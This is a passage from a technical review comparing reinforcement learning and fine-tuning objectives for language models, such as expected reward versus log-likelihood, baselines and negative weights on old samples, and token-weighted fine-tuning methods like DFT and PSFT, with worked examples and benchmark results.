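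Over a single short step, maximizing expected reward raises average success more than maximizing the logarithm does. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) compares objectives by how much they improve a chosen measure per unit of distance the parameters move. In the model with one logit per prompt, a step along the gradient of the logarithm raises the average success probability of the easy and hard prompts by about half as much as an equally long step along the gradient of expected reward. The better objective for average success therefore depends on how long training lasts.

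Zheng also points out that larger weights mean longer steps, so a comparison at one learning rate can mistake a longer step for a better objective. This bears on the MaxRL results. Tajwar and colleagues tried several learning rates on ImageNet, but they report only one for the mazes, one for GSM8K and one for the larger models. (Optimizers that rescale each step automatically would reduce the problem.)

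RL2ML is a family of objectives with weight p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives the logarithm. Larger values emphasize hard prompts even more. If one of eight responses is correct, the method multiplies that response's score function by 0.125 at γ = 0, by 0.39 at γ = 0.5, by 1 at γ = 1 and by 4.5 at γ = 2. If all eight are correct, it multiplies their average score function by 1 for every γ. A high γ therefore amplifies the noisiest updates, which are those based on the fewest successes. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation measure, the noise and how sensitive each prompt is to training, so the logarithm is a reference point but not always the best choice.

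The argument is purely theoretical, but Tajwar and colleagues tested an objective with weight 1/(2√p), which is half the weight for γ = 0.5. MaxRL beat it by about 20% on GSM8K with 2,048 attempts, and matched or beat it on the larger mathematics benchmarks. This result favours the logarithm over that one alternative, but is little evidence about values of γ between 0.5 and 1, or above 1.

### Giving hard prompts more samples

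MaxRL undercorrects for difficulty when it draws the same number of responses for every prompt. If it draws eight per prompt and skips groups with no correct response, the easy prompt gets 99% of its full gradient of log p and the hard one gets only 6.8%. Dividing each gradient by its percentage would remove the imbalance on average, but it would greatly amplify the noise on hard prompts and wouldn't produce any more successes.

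Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, instead move responses from easy prompts to hard ones without changing the total. The ideal number for a prompt is

N = 1 + c / [ −log(1 − p) ]

with the constant c set to use up the budget. For the easy and hard prompts with 16 responses between them, this gives 1.2 and 14.8, before rounding and limits on the number per prompt. Both prompts then get 13% of their full gradient. The relative weights are now right, but mostly because the easy prompt has lost so much. SERA has to estimate p from earlier passes through the data, and it drops prompts whose responses are unlikely to include both a success and a failure.

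On ImageNet, where the exact gradient is available, reallocation raised the cosine similarity between the sampled and exact gradients from 0.43 to 0.63. On GSM8K, with an average of 16 responses per prompt, it raised pass@256 from 72.2% to 77.3% and single-attempt accuracy from 32.6% to 33.0%. The model before reinforcement learning had a pass@256 of 84.4%, so MaxRL and SERA both lost coverage in this experiment. PKPO reached a pass@256 of 90.2%, but its single-attempt accuracy was only 19.9%. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiment, which used 128 responses per prompt, MaxRL stayed above the starting model for much of training.

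### When expected reward is the safer choice

Expected reward is the average score on a single graded attempt. If users see one answer and can't check it, raising a prompt's success probability from 1% to 2% helps them little, but it increases the logarithm as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. The logarithm makes more sense when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one, as with computer-checked proofs, or when the model should eventually master the prompts that are hard today.

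Errors in the training data are another reason to prefer expected reward. Suppose 1% of the prompts have a wrong answer key, which the model's answers match 1% of the time, and the model succeeds half the time on all other prompts. The faulty prompts then receive about 0.02% of the total weight on rewarded responses under expected reward, compared with 1% under the logarithm. With MaxRL, they receive about 0.08% with 8 responses per prompt and 0.7% with 128, so a larger sampling budget makes it more sensitive to bad labels. An ideal SERA allocation brings the share to 1% at any budget, because it gives all prompts the same fraction of their full gradient.

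A checker that makes mistakes causes the same problem even when every answer key is right. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong responses. On a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time, about 1% of accepted responses are wrong. On a prompt that it answers correctly once in 1,000 tries, about 91% are wrong, like the spurious programs of Guu and colleagues. The logarithm gives both prompts the same total weight, while expected reward gives the second about a fiftieth as much as the first. These figures reflect only the weights, and the harm in practice also depends on whether the errors push the model in a consistent direction. A prompt that never produces an accepted response wastes samples but does no other harm under either objective.

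## What is lost by imitating only the good samples?

Imitating only the good samples mainly slows learning. The trainer discards what the failures show about answers to avoid, and a round of training may hardly change the policy. In return, the objective has a finite optimum, so training stays stable on old data. Negative weights let the model learn from failures too, but on a fixed batch they can keep changing the model without limit.

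### Negative weights on a fixed batch

Expectation-maximization needs nonnegative weights because it fits the policy to a distribution. REINFORCE can also use negative weights, because it only needs an update direction. Negative weights are safe when the samples come from the current policy, because a bad answer is sampled less often as it becomes less likely, so the updates push its probability down less.

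In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 4, suppose the policy has moved from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.01, 0.45, 0.54). With fresh samples, the average update lowers A's logit by only 0.02 times the learning rate, whatever the baseline. But if the trainer keeps using the first batch, with its average reward of 1.6 as the baseline, A makes up 60% of the samples. Every update then lowers A's logit by 0.36 times the learning rate, no matter how long training continues.

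The table shows the policy that results if the trainer keeps the first batch, subtracts a baseline b from every reward, and trains until the policy stops changing.

| Baseline b | Total weight on A, B, C | Final policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 2.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.35 | (0.27, 0.41, 0.32) | 2.36 |
| 1 | 0, 0.30, 0.30 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.0 |
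| 1.2 | −0.12, 0.24, 0.28 | (0, 0.45, 0.55) | 3.1 |
| 1.4 | −0.24, 0.18, 0.26 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 3.4 |
| 1.6 | −0.36, 0.12, 0.24 | (0, 0, 1) | 4.0 |

Once b exceeds 1, A has a negative weight and the loss no longer has a finite optimum. The policy settles anyway, because A's probability can't fall below zero. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a softmax policy with one logit per answer converges to

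π(y) = max( μ(y) × (r(y) − b) − c, 0 ) / ( J(μ) − b )

when b is below J(μ), the average reward of the sampler μ. The constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Once b reaches J(μ), usually only one answer survives.

Subtracting the same baseline c from every reward can eliminate an answer that the sampler seldom gives, however good it is, even though a high baseline does best in the table. Suppose the sampler had given A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, for an average reward of 1.42. A baseline of 1 raises C's probability to 0.07 and the expected reward to 2.14, and each later round on fresh samples would triple the odds of C against B. With any baseline above about 1.10, C disappears and the policy always answers B, which earns 2. Arnal and colleagues saw the same effect in a test with 100 actions. When the baseline reached the sampler's average reward, the policy collapsed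 onto a single suboptimal action, and 40 rounds with refreshed samples didn't bring the others back.

### Letting old failures fade

In a neural network, a logit that keeps falling also harms other answers, because the answers share parameters. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each training question in GSM8K. They gave correct solutions a reward of +1 and all others −1, then trained the model on this one batch. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its solutions contained no readable answer. PPO stalled because it stops learning from a sample once the sample's probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction.

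Their method, TOPR, treats good and bad samples differently. The table compares it with the alternatives. In the table, "ratio" means the importance-sampling ratio of policy to sampler.

| Method | Good samples multiplied by | Bad samples multiplied by | Loss has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good samples only | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| REINFORCE on old samples | 1 | 1 | No |
| Importance sampling | Ratio | Ratio | Yes |
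| TOPR | 1 | Ratio, at most 1 | Yes |

If A's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.06, TOPR pushes it down a tenth as hard as before, much as fresh samples would. It doesn't apply the ratio to good samples, because a good answer with a very low probability would then recover very slowly.

Training on only the correct solutions was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy on GSM8K than TOPR. Most of the difference came from test questions that the model had rarely or never answered correctly. A later experiment kept only one correct solution per question and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. After several rounds, it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% with ordinary sampling. It worked less well early in training on the harder MATH dataset, where correct solutions were scarce and each one mattered more.

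In the toy example with b = 1.6, TOPR and training on good samples alone have the same optimum, (0, 1/3, 2/3), because fitting B and C already leaves no probability for A. The two methods differ during training in how they affect answers missing from the batch. If the batch holds only C, with weight 1, the logits move by (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), so B's logit falls even though the batch contains no information about B. Adding A with weight −1 changes the step to (−1, 0, +1), which leaves B's logit unchanged. Le Roux and colleagues derive this effect for their method in general, showing that including failures makes the change to the policy more local.

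Part of TOPR's gain, however, came from better formatting. It was the only one of the four methods compared that clearly reduced the share of solutions without a readable answer.

They also varied the balance between good and bad samples by changing the baseline. A baseline equal to the average reward gives the two groups equal total weight. Accuracy peaked when good samples had 10–20% of the weight. If half the batch is correct, giving good samples 15% of the weight requires a baseline of 0.7, well above the average reward of 0.

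### Lowering the baseline instead

Arnal and colleagues recommend the opposite, a baseline slightly below the average. Their method, asymmetric REINFORCE, doesn't reduce the weight of old failures, so a high baseline can cause the collapse seen in the toy example. This probably explains why the two groups disagree.

They trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on MATH, sampling eight responses per problem and refreshing the sampler only every 250 steps. Correct responses received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. With Llama 8B, all seven runs that used the group average as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower stayed stable. Within the stable range, accuracy rose as the baseline approached the average.

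Lowering the baseline pulls the model more strongly towards the older policy that generated the samples, so *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes asymmetric REINFORCE as plain REINFORCE plus imitation of everything that policy wrote. For example, if all eight responses to a problem are wrong and the baseline is 0.1 below their mean reward, each response gets a weight of +0.1, and the model is trained to imitate wrong answers.

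Arnal and colleagues found that their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE, beat GRPO on old samples, though they call for more testing. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the two separately and reported mixed results. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO, but GRPO did better on all three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions.

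Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study when an update computed from old samples leaves the best policy unchanged, which is a weaker requirement than improvement. Within a broad class of updates, they find only two ways to meet this requirement. One is importance sampling over whole responses, which is very noisy for long texts. The other is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward and use the right baseline.

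The second way works because the penalized reward, r − β log(π / π_ref), is the same for every answer once the policy matches the tilted target. In the running example at β = 1, it is 2.23 for A, B and C. Subtracting 2.23 makes every weight zero, so the policy stops changing, wherever the samples came from. The penalty also limits the harm from negative weights. If A's probability fell to 0.01, its penalized reward would rise to 5.09, and its weight would turn positive.

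Cao and colleagues then show that lowering the baseline slightly reduces the data coverage their guarantee requires. With the plain group average, the data must cover every policy the model could represent. After the change, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, because the extra imitation discourages answers for which the data provide little evidence. The reduction in the baseline can shrink as the number of prompts grows. The proof relies on the KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues left out of their main method, and assumes that actions have predictable consequences. The result supports lowering the baseline more than it explains the earlier experiments.

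### How little a round of imitation can change

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which a round of rejection sampling fine-tuning barely improves the policy. One action succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with 0.505, and the policy picks each half the time. The better action makes up 50.5% of the successes. Imitating them raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better action.

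The failures contain the missing information. Subtracting a baseline of 0.49 gives each success a weight of 0.51 and each failure a weight of −0.49. The average weight is then 0.005 for the worse action and 0.015 for the better one. Because both averages are positive, the policy can be fitted to completion, and it then picks the better action 75% of the time, which closes half of the gap in one round. This calculation assumes exact averages, however. Telling the two actions apart takes on the order of 20,000 trials of each, and with fewer trials a high baseline amplifies the noise.

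Without the failures, the trainer has to repeat the round many times. Each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.505/0.495, so raising its probability to 90% takes about 110 rounds. Brun and Sun also give a bound that holds however close the second-best action is to the best. If the best action starts with probability D, log(1/D) / ε rounds are enough to bring the policy's success rate within ε of that action's.

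Russo also identifies the problem that one round solves exactly. It finds the largest first-order improvement subject to a limit on the χ² divergence from the old policy:

χ²(π ‖ π_old) = average over π_old of ( π(y) / π_old(y) − 1 )²

The limit on policy change equals the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by the square of their mean, so the trainer doesn't choose it. At every state, the χ² divergence and the relative gain both equal this limit, which is 0.328 in the running example. Ghosh and colleagues' formula already gave the gain for a single step. Russo links the gain to a limit on policy change and extends the result to tasks of several steps.

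The χ² limit tightly restricts how much the probability of a rare action can increase. If an action has a probability of one in a million and the allowed divergence is 1, its probability can rise to about 0.001 under χ², compared with about 0.095 under KL(new ‖ old).

A trainer can improve the policy faster by being stricter about which samples count as good. In the running example, keeping only answers with a reward of at least 2 and weighting them equally gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), with an expected reward of 2.5 instead of 2.125. But when rewards are partly random, a strict threshold can favour actions that were merely lucky. Russo simulates 99 actions whose rewards average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1, and one that reliably earns about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable action and do better than plain reward weighting. When the threshold is too high, the volatile actions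 exceed it more often than the reliable one, and training makes the policy worse than the one that generated the samples.

### Imitating successes at another task

A trainer can use every run, including the failures, by relabeling each failure as a success at a different task. If a robot sets out for the door and ends up at the window, the run becomes a demonstration of how to reach the window. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that imitating relabeled runs can make a policy worse.

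Suppose that turning left leads to the door 80% of the time and to the window 20%, while turning right leads to the door 40% of the time and to the window 60%. The robot already behaves as well as it can, turning left on the command "door" and right on the command "window", so it succeeds 80% and 60% of the time. The trainer gives each command equally often and relabels the runs by where they ended. In two thirds of the runs that reached the door, the robot had turned left. A robot that imitates these runs turns left only two thirds of the time on the command "door", and its success rate falls from 80% to 67%. For the window, it falls from 60% to 50%.

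Eysenbach and colleagues split the method into two steps. The first averages the robot's behaviour over all commands, and the second reweights that average by how well each action serves the task. The second step is the usual reward-weighted update and improves on the average, but the averaging can lose more than the reweighting gains. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because the problem is the distribution that the robot imitates.

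This doesn't contradict Dayan and Hinton's proof, because their method collects experience for a single task and so has nothing to average. For several tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest training a second model to imitate the average behaviour, dividing by its probabilities, and applying the resulting weights to the policy for each command. In the robot example, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

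The benefit of the correction depends on the data. The median improvement was 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but 149% when the researchers skewed the actions and 62% when they skewed the goals. Averaging does little harm when different tasks lead to different states or require similar actions.

### Answers that never appear in the batch

Positive weights can't single out a good answer that the sampler never produced. Negative weights can raise unsampled answers, but only indiscriminately. If the batch contains only A, with weight −1, a step with learning rate 1 raises B from 0.30 to 0.44 and C from 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already likely, which need not be good. (A neural network may also raise answers that resemble the good ones in the batch.)

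Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of draws a model needs to produce a best response, which is 10 for the starting policy in the running example. They prove that REINFORCE can increase this number exponentially while the expected reward keeps rising, even with exact gradients. They call this coverage collapse.

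A variation on the running example shows how it starts. Let the policy be (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) and let C earn 2.2, slightly more than B's 2. The policy gradient on the logits is about (−0.091, +0.077, +0.015). B's logit rises more than C's because B is far more common. After a step with learning rate 1, the expected reward rises from 1.91 to 1.92, but C's probability falls from 0.050 to 0.048. If this goes on for long, C becomes so rare that the gradient can hardly raise its probability again.

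In Huang and colleagues' construction, the starting model needs at most six draws to find a best response, yet the number of training steps grows exponentially as the allowed gap to the best reward shrinks. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve enough, and a weak penalty has little effect until C is already very rare.

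Their remedy is a strong penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which the trainer keeps resetting to the latest policy. The target of each round is then the exponentially tilted version of the current policy. No response has a higher reward than the best ones, so a round that reaches its target exactly never makes them less likely. In the variation above, one round at β = 1 raises C from 0.050 to 0.064. If every round only comes close enough to its target, the probability of producing a best response still never falls below half its value before training on most prompts.

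With this change, the number of steps a simplified version of PPO needs to reach a gap of ε on the same problem grows roughly as 1/ε³ rather than exponentially. The proof covers policies that are linear in fixed features, and the collapse occurs in a problem designed to produce it. The theorems don't show how often large models lose their best responses this way, which is an empirical question.

### When good samples are enough

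In the same variation, fitting the reward-weighted target completely raises the probability of C, the best answer, from 0.050 to 0.058, because the highest reward can't be below average. REINFORCE starts out towards the same target, but its first step in the logits lowers C's probability. Huang and colleagues set out to find a guarantee for policy gradient, and they note that fine-tuning on a base model's high-reward samples already had it. The number of samples that fine-tuning needs depends on how often the base model produces the best responses.

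Positive-only training is also simple. It runs on ordinary fine-tuning code and needs no baseline, importance ratios or record of the sampler's probabilities. It can also reuse a batch for many steps without correction, because the successes define a target that stays fixed as the policy changes.

A language model that fits that target well also performs well. Russo proves that if a model's average loss on successful responses exceeds the lowest possible value by Δ, its success probability differs from that of the exact target by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 could lower the success probability by at most 10 percentage points. The bound requires each action to have only one possible outcome, which holds when a model only adds tokens to its own text. Keeping Δ small is hard for long responses, because it is the excess over the whole response, so small errors at each of a thousand tokens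 add up.

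## Which results in recent unifications of fine-tuning were already known?

Most of the theory was already known, and one recent lower bound is weaker than the version Dayan and Hinton used in 1997. The new papers mainly contribute ways to weight individual tokens and tests on language models. The test results conflict on which weights work best.

### The formula in DeepSeekMath

DeepSeekMath writes the update of every training method as

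∇J = average over (x, y) of (1/|y|) × sum over t of GC(x, y, t) × ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and the average is over the method's data source. The gradient coefficient, GC, is the weight the algorithm computes for token t from the reward. In the table, ρ stands for log(π / π_ref), y⁺ for a preferred response and y⁻ for a rejected one.

| Method | Data source | Reward function | Gradient coefficient |
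|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Responses that people selected | None | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The fine-tuned model | Rule that checks the answer | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| DPO | Pairs from the fine-tuned model | Human preference or a rule | σ(β ρ(y⁻) − β ρ(y⁺)), added for y⁺ and subtracted for y⁻ |
| PPO | The current policy | Reward model | The token's advantage |
| GRPO | The current policy | Reward model | The group-based advantage + β (π_ref / π − 1) |

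The DPO entry leaves out a constant factor of β. The last two entries assume one update per batch, so PPO's limits on the change in probability have no effect.

Williams's 1992 rule, REINFORCE, already had the form of weighted maximum likelihood, with reward minus baseline as the weight. In 2018, Tan and colleagues derived maximum likelihood and a form of policy gradient from one objective, although Lv and colleagues describe why the two signals can work together as largely unexplored. DeepSeekMath added newer methods to this framework and ran experiments that varied the data source and the weights separately.

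Writing out the weights also helps to show what an algorithm really optimizes. GRPO's penalty is meant to estimate KL(policy ‖ reference). But averaging its part of the weight over the policy's own draws gives

sum over y of π(y | x) × ( π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) − 1 ) × ∇ log π(y | x) = sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

because the −1 drops out like any baseline. This is an imitation step towards the reference policy, like the drift towards an old sampler, so it lowers KL(reference ‖ policy) instead.

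Dividing by the response length |y| also changes the objective. If every token in a response has the same weight, training on fresh samples follows the gradient of the average of weight divided by length, not the average reward. Each token in a correct 100-token response then counts ten times as much as each token in a correct 1,000-token response. A baseline also no longer cancels, because its contribution depends on length.

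### Fine-tuning as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg show that fine-tuning on curated data maximizes a lower bound on expected reward, and they present this as a clarification of existing literature. Let π_ref be the policy that wrote the responses before anyone filtered them, and let u(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The expected reward is

J(π) = sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × r(y) × u(y)

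For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u. If no reward is negative, it follows that

J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) + sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × r(y) × log u(y)

Now let the reward be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for any other, and let c be the share that passes. The bound becomes

J(π) ≥ c × (average of log π over passing responses) + c × (1 − average of log π_ref over passing responses)

Only the first term depends on the trained policy, and maximizing it is ordinary fine-tuning on the passing responses.

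Ghosh and colleagues had published this inequality in 2020, with the current policy in place of π_ref. Eysenbach and colleagues derived a logarithmic version the same year. They pointed out that reinforcement learning methods with a supervised learning step might be maximizing a lower bound on expected reward. In their account, the best data distribution q maximizes average log reward minus KL(q ‖ π), so q is the reward-weighted target.

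*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* prints the bound without its second term. The log-probability of a discrete response is never positive, so the printed right-hand side is never positive either. The inequality is true but trivial, since a success probability can't be negative. The table shows this for the running example when only C earns a reward and π_ref is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Probability of C (the expected reward) | Bound as printed | Complete bound | Dayan and Hinton's bound |
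|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The complete bound is exact at the reference policy and loosens as the policy moves away. The last column comes from the expectation-maximization proof. If X is the average gain in log-likelihood on the reward-weighted target, that proof gives a lower bound of J(π_ref) × eˣ, while the recent bound is J(π_ref) × (1 + X). The older bound is never weaker, because eˣ ≥ 1 + X.

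The missing term doesn't depend on the parameters, so it doesn't affect training, but it matters when comparing bounds. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* states a theorem that weighting each demonstration by its probability under the current policy gives a strictly tighter bound than the fine-tuning bound whenever those probabilities differ. This can't hold for the complete bounds. Suppose A and C are both correct and the policy still equals the reference. The fine-tuning bound then gives 0.70, the exact success probability, while the reweighted bound gives 0.57.

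### Which policy wrote the human data?

When a model writes the responses and a program filters them, π_ref is that model. The bound is exact when training starts, and Dayan and Hinton's guarantee of improvement applies. When people write the responses, π_ref is the distribution over what they might have written, which nobody can compute. The bound is then exact for a policy that writes as they do, and the starting model may be far from that policy.

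Suppose human experts always answer C. The lower bound on the success probability becomes 1 + log π(C), which is −1.30 for the starting policy and stays negative, and therefore uninformative, until C's probability exceeds 0.37. Longer responses make the bound much weaker. If all the human responses are correct, the bound is 1 − KL(human ‖ policy), and a divergence of only 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which makes the bound −4. Dayan and Hinton's version guarantees a success probability of at least e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, which is positive but hardly useful. The lower bound is therefore a better explanation of why fine-tuning works on a model's own filtered responses than of why it works on human demonstrations.

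Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance-weighted fine-tuning (iw-SFT), which multiplies each sample's weight by π / π_ref. If the ratio covers the whole response and the data really come from π_ref, this is the importance sampling that Le Roux used in 2016. For human data, the denominator is unknown. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of iw-SFT in which a reference model replaces the human writers and the ratios stay between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is the starting model, all ratios equal 1 at first, so training begins as ordinary fine-tuning and then gives more weight to whatever the model has already learned.

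Qin and Springenberg report that a model trained with iw-SFT scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, equivalent to 20 of its 30 problems. Other groups' results with this method vary with the starting model, as the comparisons below show.

### The inverse-probability weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the fine-tuning update for a demonstration y* as an average over the policy's own draws:

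∇ log π(y* | x) = sum over y of π(y | x) × [ 1(y = y*) / π(y | x) ] × ∇ log π(y | x)

The indicator 1(y = y*) is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for any other response. Fine-tuning thus looks like a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for an exact match, with an additional weight of 1/π. In the running example with only C rewarded, the two updates are

- fine-tuning: (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9)
- policy gradient: (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09)

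The factor of ten between them is 1/π(C). Removing it leaves ∇π(y* | x), so training maximizes the probability of the demonstration instead of its logarithm, as Wu and colleagues show in an appendix. When the demonstration is the only correct answer, its probability is the success probability, so the inverse-probability weight is just the difference between maximizing average success and maximizing its logarithm, which Guu and colleagues described in 2017.

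The weight 1/π multiplies ∇π, which shrinks in proportion to π, so the product stays bounded even when the model assigns a demonstration very low probability. For softmax logits, the norm of this product, the score function, is at most √2. Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the weight makes gradients excessively large for unlikely demonstrations, and *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the derivation and calls the effect gradient explosion. The weight would cause huge variance if the trainer sampled from the policy until the demonstration appeared, but fine-tuning takes the demonstration from the data. A more defensible criticism is that much of the fine-tuning update comes from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, some of which are noise.

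Viewing fine-tuning as a policy gradient doesn't determine how to correct it. Wu and colleagues' method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the update by the model's probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same comparison but argues that fine-tuning lacks a baseline, so it subtracts the success probability p from the constant weight of 1. If the demonstration is the only correct answer, DFT gives it a weight of p and the other method gives it 1 − p. These weights are 0.1 and 0.9 for C, and 0.9 and 0.1 for an answer the model already gives 90% of the time. The 2026 paper calls its correction a baseline, but it isn't one in Williams's sense, because the average is over demonstrations rather than samples from the policy. Subtracting p therefore changes the objective from log p to log p − p.

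### From whole responses to tokens

DFT hardly works when it weights each response by the probability of the whole response, because that probability is so small for long responses that the weight almost removes the update. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 15.75% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.92% before training. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own probability, which raised the average to 31.58%.

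The token version has a different objective, though. Suppose a demonstration has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The policy gradient for an exact match weights both score functions by 0.09, the probability of the whole response. Token-level DFT weights them by 0.9 and 0.1. It therefore maximizes the sum of the token probabilities, which is the expected number of correct tokens when the model guesses each one from the demonstration tokens before it. The theory justifies only the whole-response version, which failed, and doesn't explain why the token version succeeded.

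One explanation is that the weights filter out noise. Wu and colleagues note that Sasaki and Yamashina used a similar idea in 2020 for imitation learning from imperfect demonstrations, weighting each action by an earlier policy's confidence in it. DFT instead takes its weights from the model being trained. Wu and colleagues also discuss GOLD, a 2021 method by Pang and He that applies offline reinforcement learning to demonstrations.

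A filter of this kind should help when the model already has most of the knowledge it needs and hurt when it has to learn something new. Wu and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When they trained five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions, DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on every model, by 1.4 to 13.6 percentage points on average. On a set of factual questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

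DFT also worked on the model's own correct responses, where it averaged 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for rejection sampling fine-tuning and 32.0% for GRPO. Training with DFT pushed many token probabilities close to 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities for unlikely tokens unreduced, so part of the gain may come from a more concentrated policy rather than better reasoning.

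### Anchors and limits on DFT

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ASFT) adds a penalty of 0.05 × KL(base model ‖ policy) to the DFT loss, so the model also imitates its starting version. The penalty mattered most for medical questions, where a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had much to learn. Its average accuracy was 31.4% before training. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% after DFT and 42.0% after ASFT. The penalty alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding one to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 31.0%. With 100,000 examples, DFT reached 38.1% and ASFT 40.0%. In mathematics, ASFT beat DFT with 10,000 and 100,000 examples but fell slightly behind with 30,000.

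Zhu and colleagues adapt PPO's clipping in proximal supervised fine-tuning (PSFT), which stops training on a token once its probability has risen by 28% since the last refresh of the comparison policy. Rare tokens can still become common, but only over many refreshes. Going from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 25 rises of 28%. Zhu and colleagues state that PSFT isn't a policy-gradient method, even though it borrows PPO's formula.

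They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long mathematical solutions and also tested how well it still followed instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.1 | 54.4 |
| PSFT | 19.4 | 73.0 |
| iw-SFT | 17.6 | 43.9 |
| DFT | 10.7 | 47.3 |

PSFT's main advantage here is that the model retains more of its existing abilities. With a higher learning rate, PSFT reached 22.5% on AIME and 71.3% on instruction following. Subsequent GRPO training also gave slightly better results from the PSFT model, averaging 53.3% on mathematics compared with 52.4% from the fine-tuned model.

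DFT's result contrasts with a test by Wu and colleagues on data from the same collection, in which DFT raised the average score from 15.9% to 38.2% and fine-tuning raised it to 29.2%. Wu and colleagues started from a model specialized in mathematics, while Zhu and colleagues started from a general assistant. This may explain much of the disagreement, since long solutions contain many tokens to which a general assistant assigns low probability.

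Gan and colleagues compared most of these methods in the same setup. Their method, group fine-tuning (GFT), trains on eight responses per prompt: one demonstration, three from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and four from the model itself. It weights the responses by GRPO's advantage and applies DFT's correction only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold. The averages below cover six of their mathematics benchmarks.

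| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5 | 48.3 | 36.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 53.6 | 40.0 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 | 40.8 |
| ASFT | 43.6 | 58.5 | 36.7 |
| PSFT | 43.9 | 53.7 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 58.8 | 37.8 |
| GFT | 54.9 | 61.8 | 41.3 |

In Gan and colleagues' tests, DFT beats fine-tuning on all three models, but by at most 3.2 points. Wu and colleagues had found a gap of 13.6 points on the smallest model. The two groups evaluated differently, since the same model, before any fine-tuning, scored 19.4% on one competition set in Wu and colleagues' tests and 30.2% in Gan and colleagues'. ASFT beats DFT on one model and does worse on the other two.

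In each of these comparisons, the group's own method did better, at least on the measures the group cared about most. Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with iw-SFT on five models, and DFT scored higher on four. On the fifth, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, iw-SFT scored 39.6% and DFT 37.2%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But on the smallest Llama model, iw-SFT scored below ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence supports using some kind of token weighting on models that are already strong in the subject, but it doesn't show which formula is best.

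### Reasoning as a hidden variable

A third claim is that training a model to reason is expectation-maximization. Two methods, ReST-EM and the later EM Policy Gradient, take their names from the procedure. The reasoning text z is the hidden variable, and the probability of the correct answer a* is

p = sum over z of π(z | x) × π(a* | x, z)

In the E-step, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the trainer keeps the texts that end in the correct answer, a*. The M-step fine-tunes the model on them. This is Dayan and Hinton's procedure with a right-or-wrong reward. Guu and colleagues had treated programs as hidden variables in the same way in 2017. The scale and the use of ordinary text as the hidden variable are newer.

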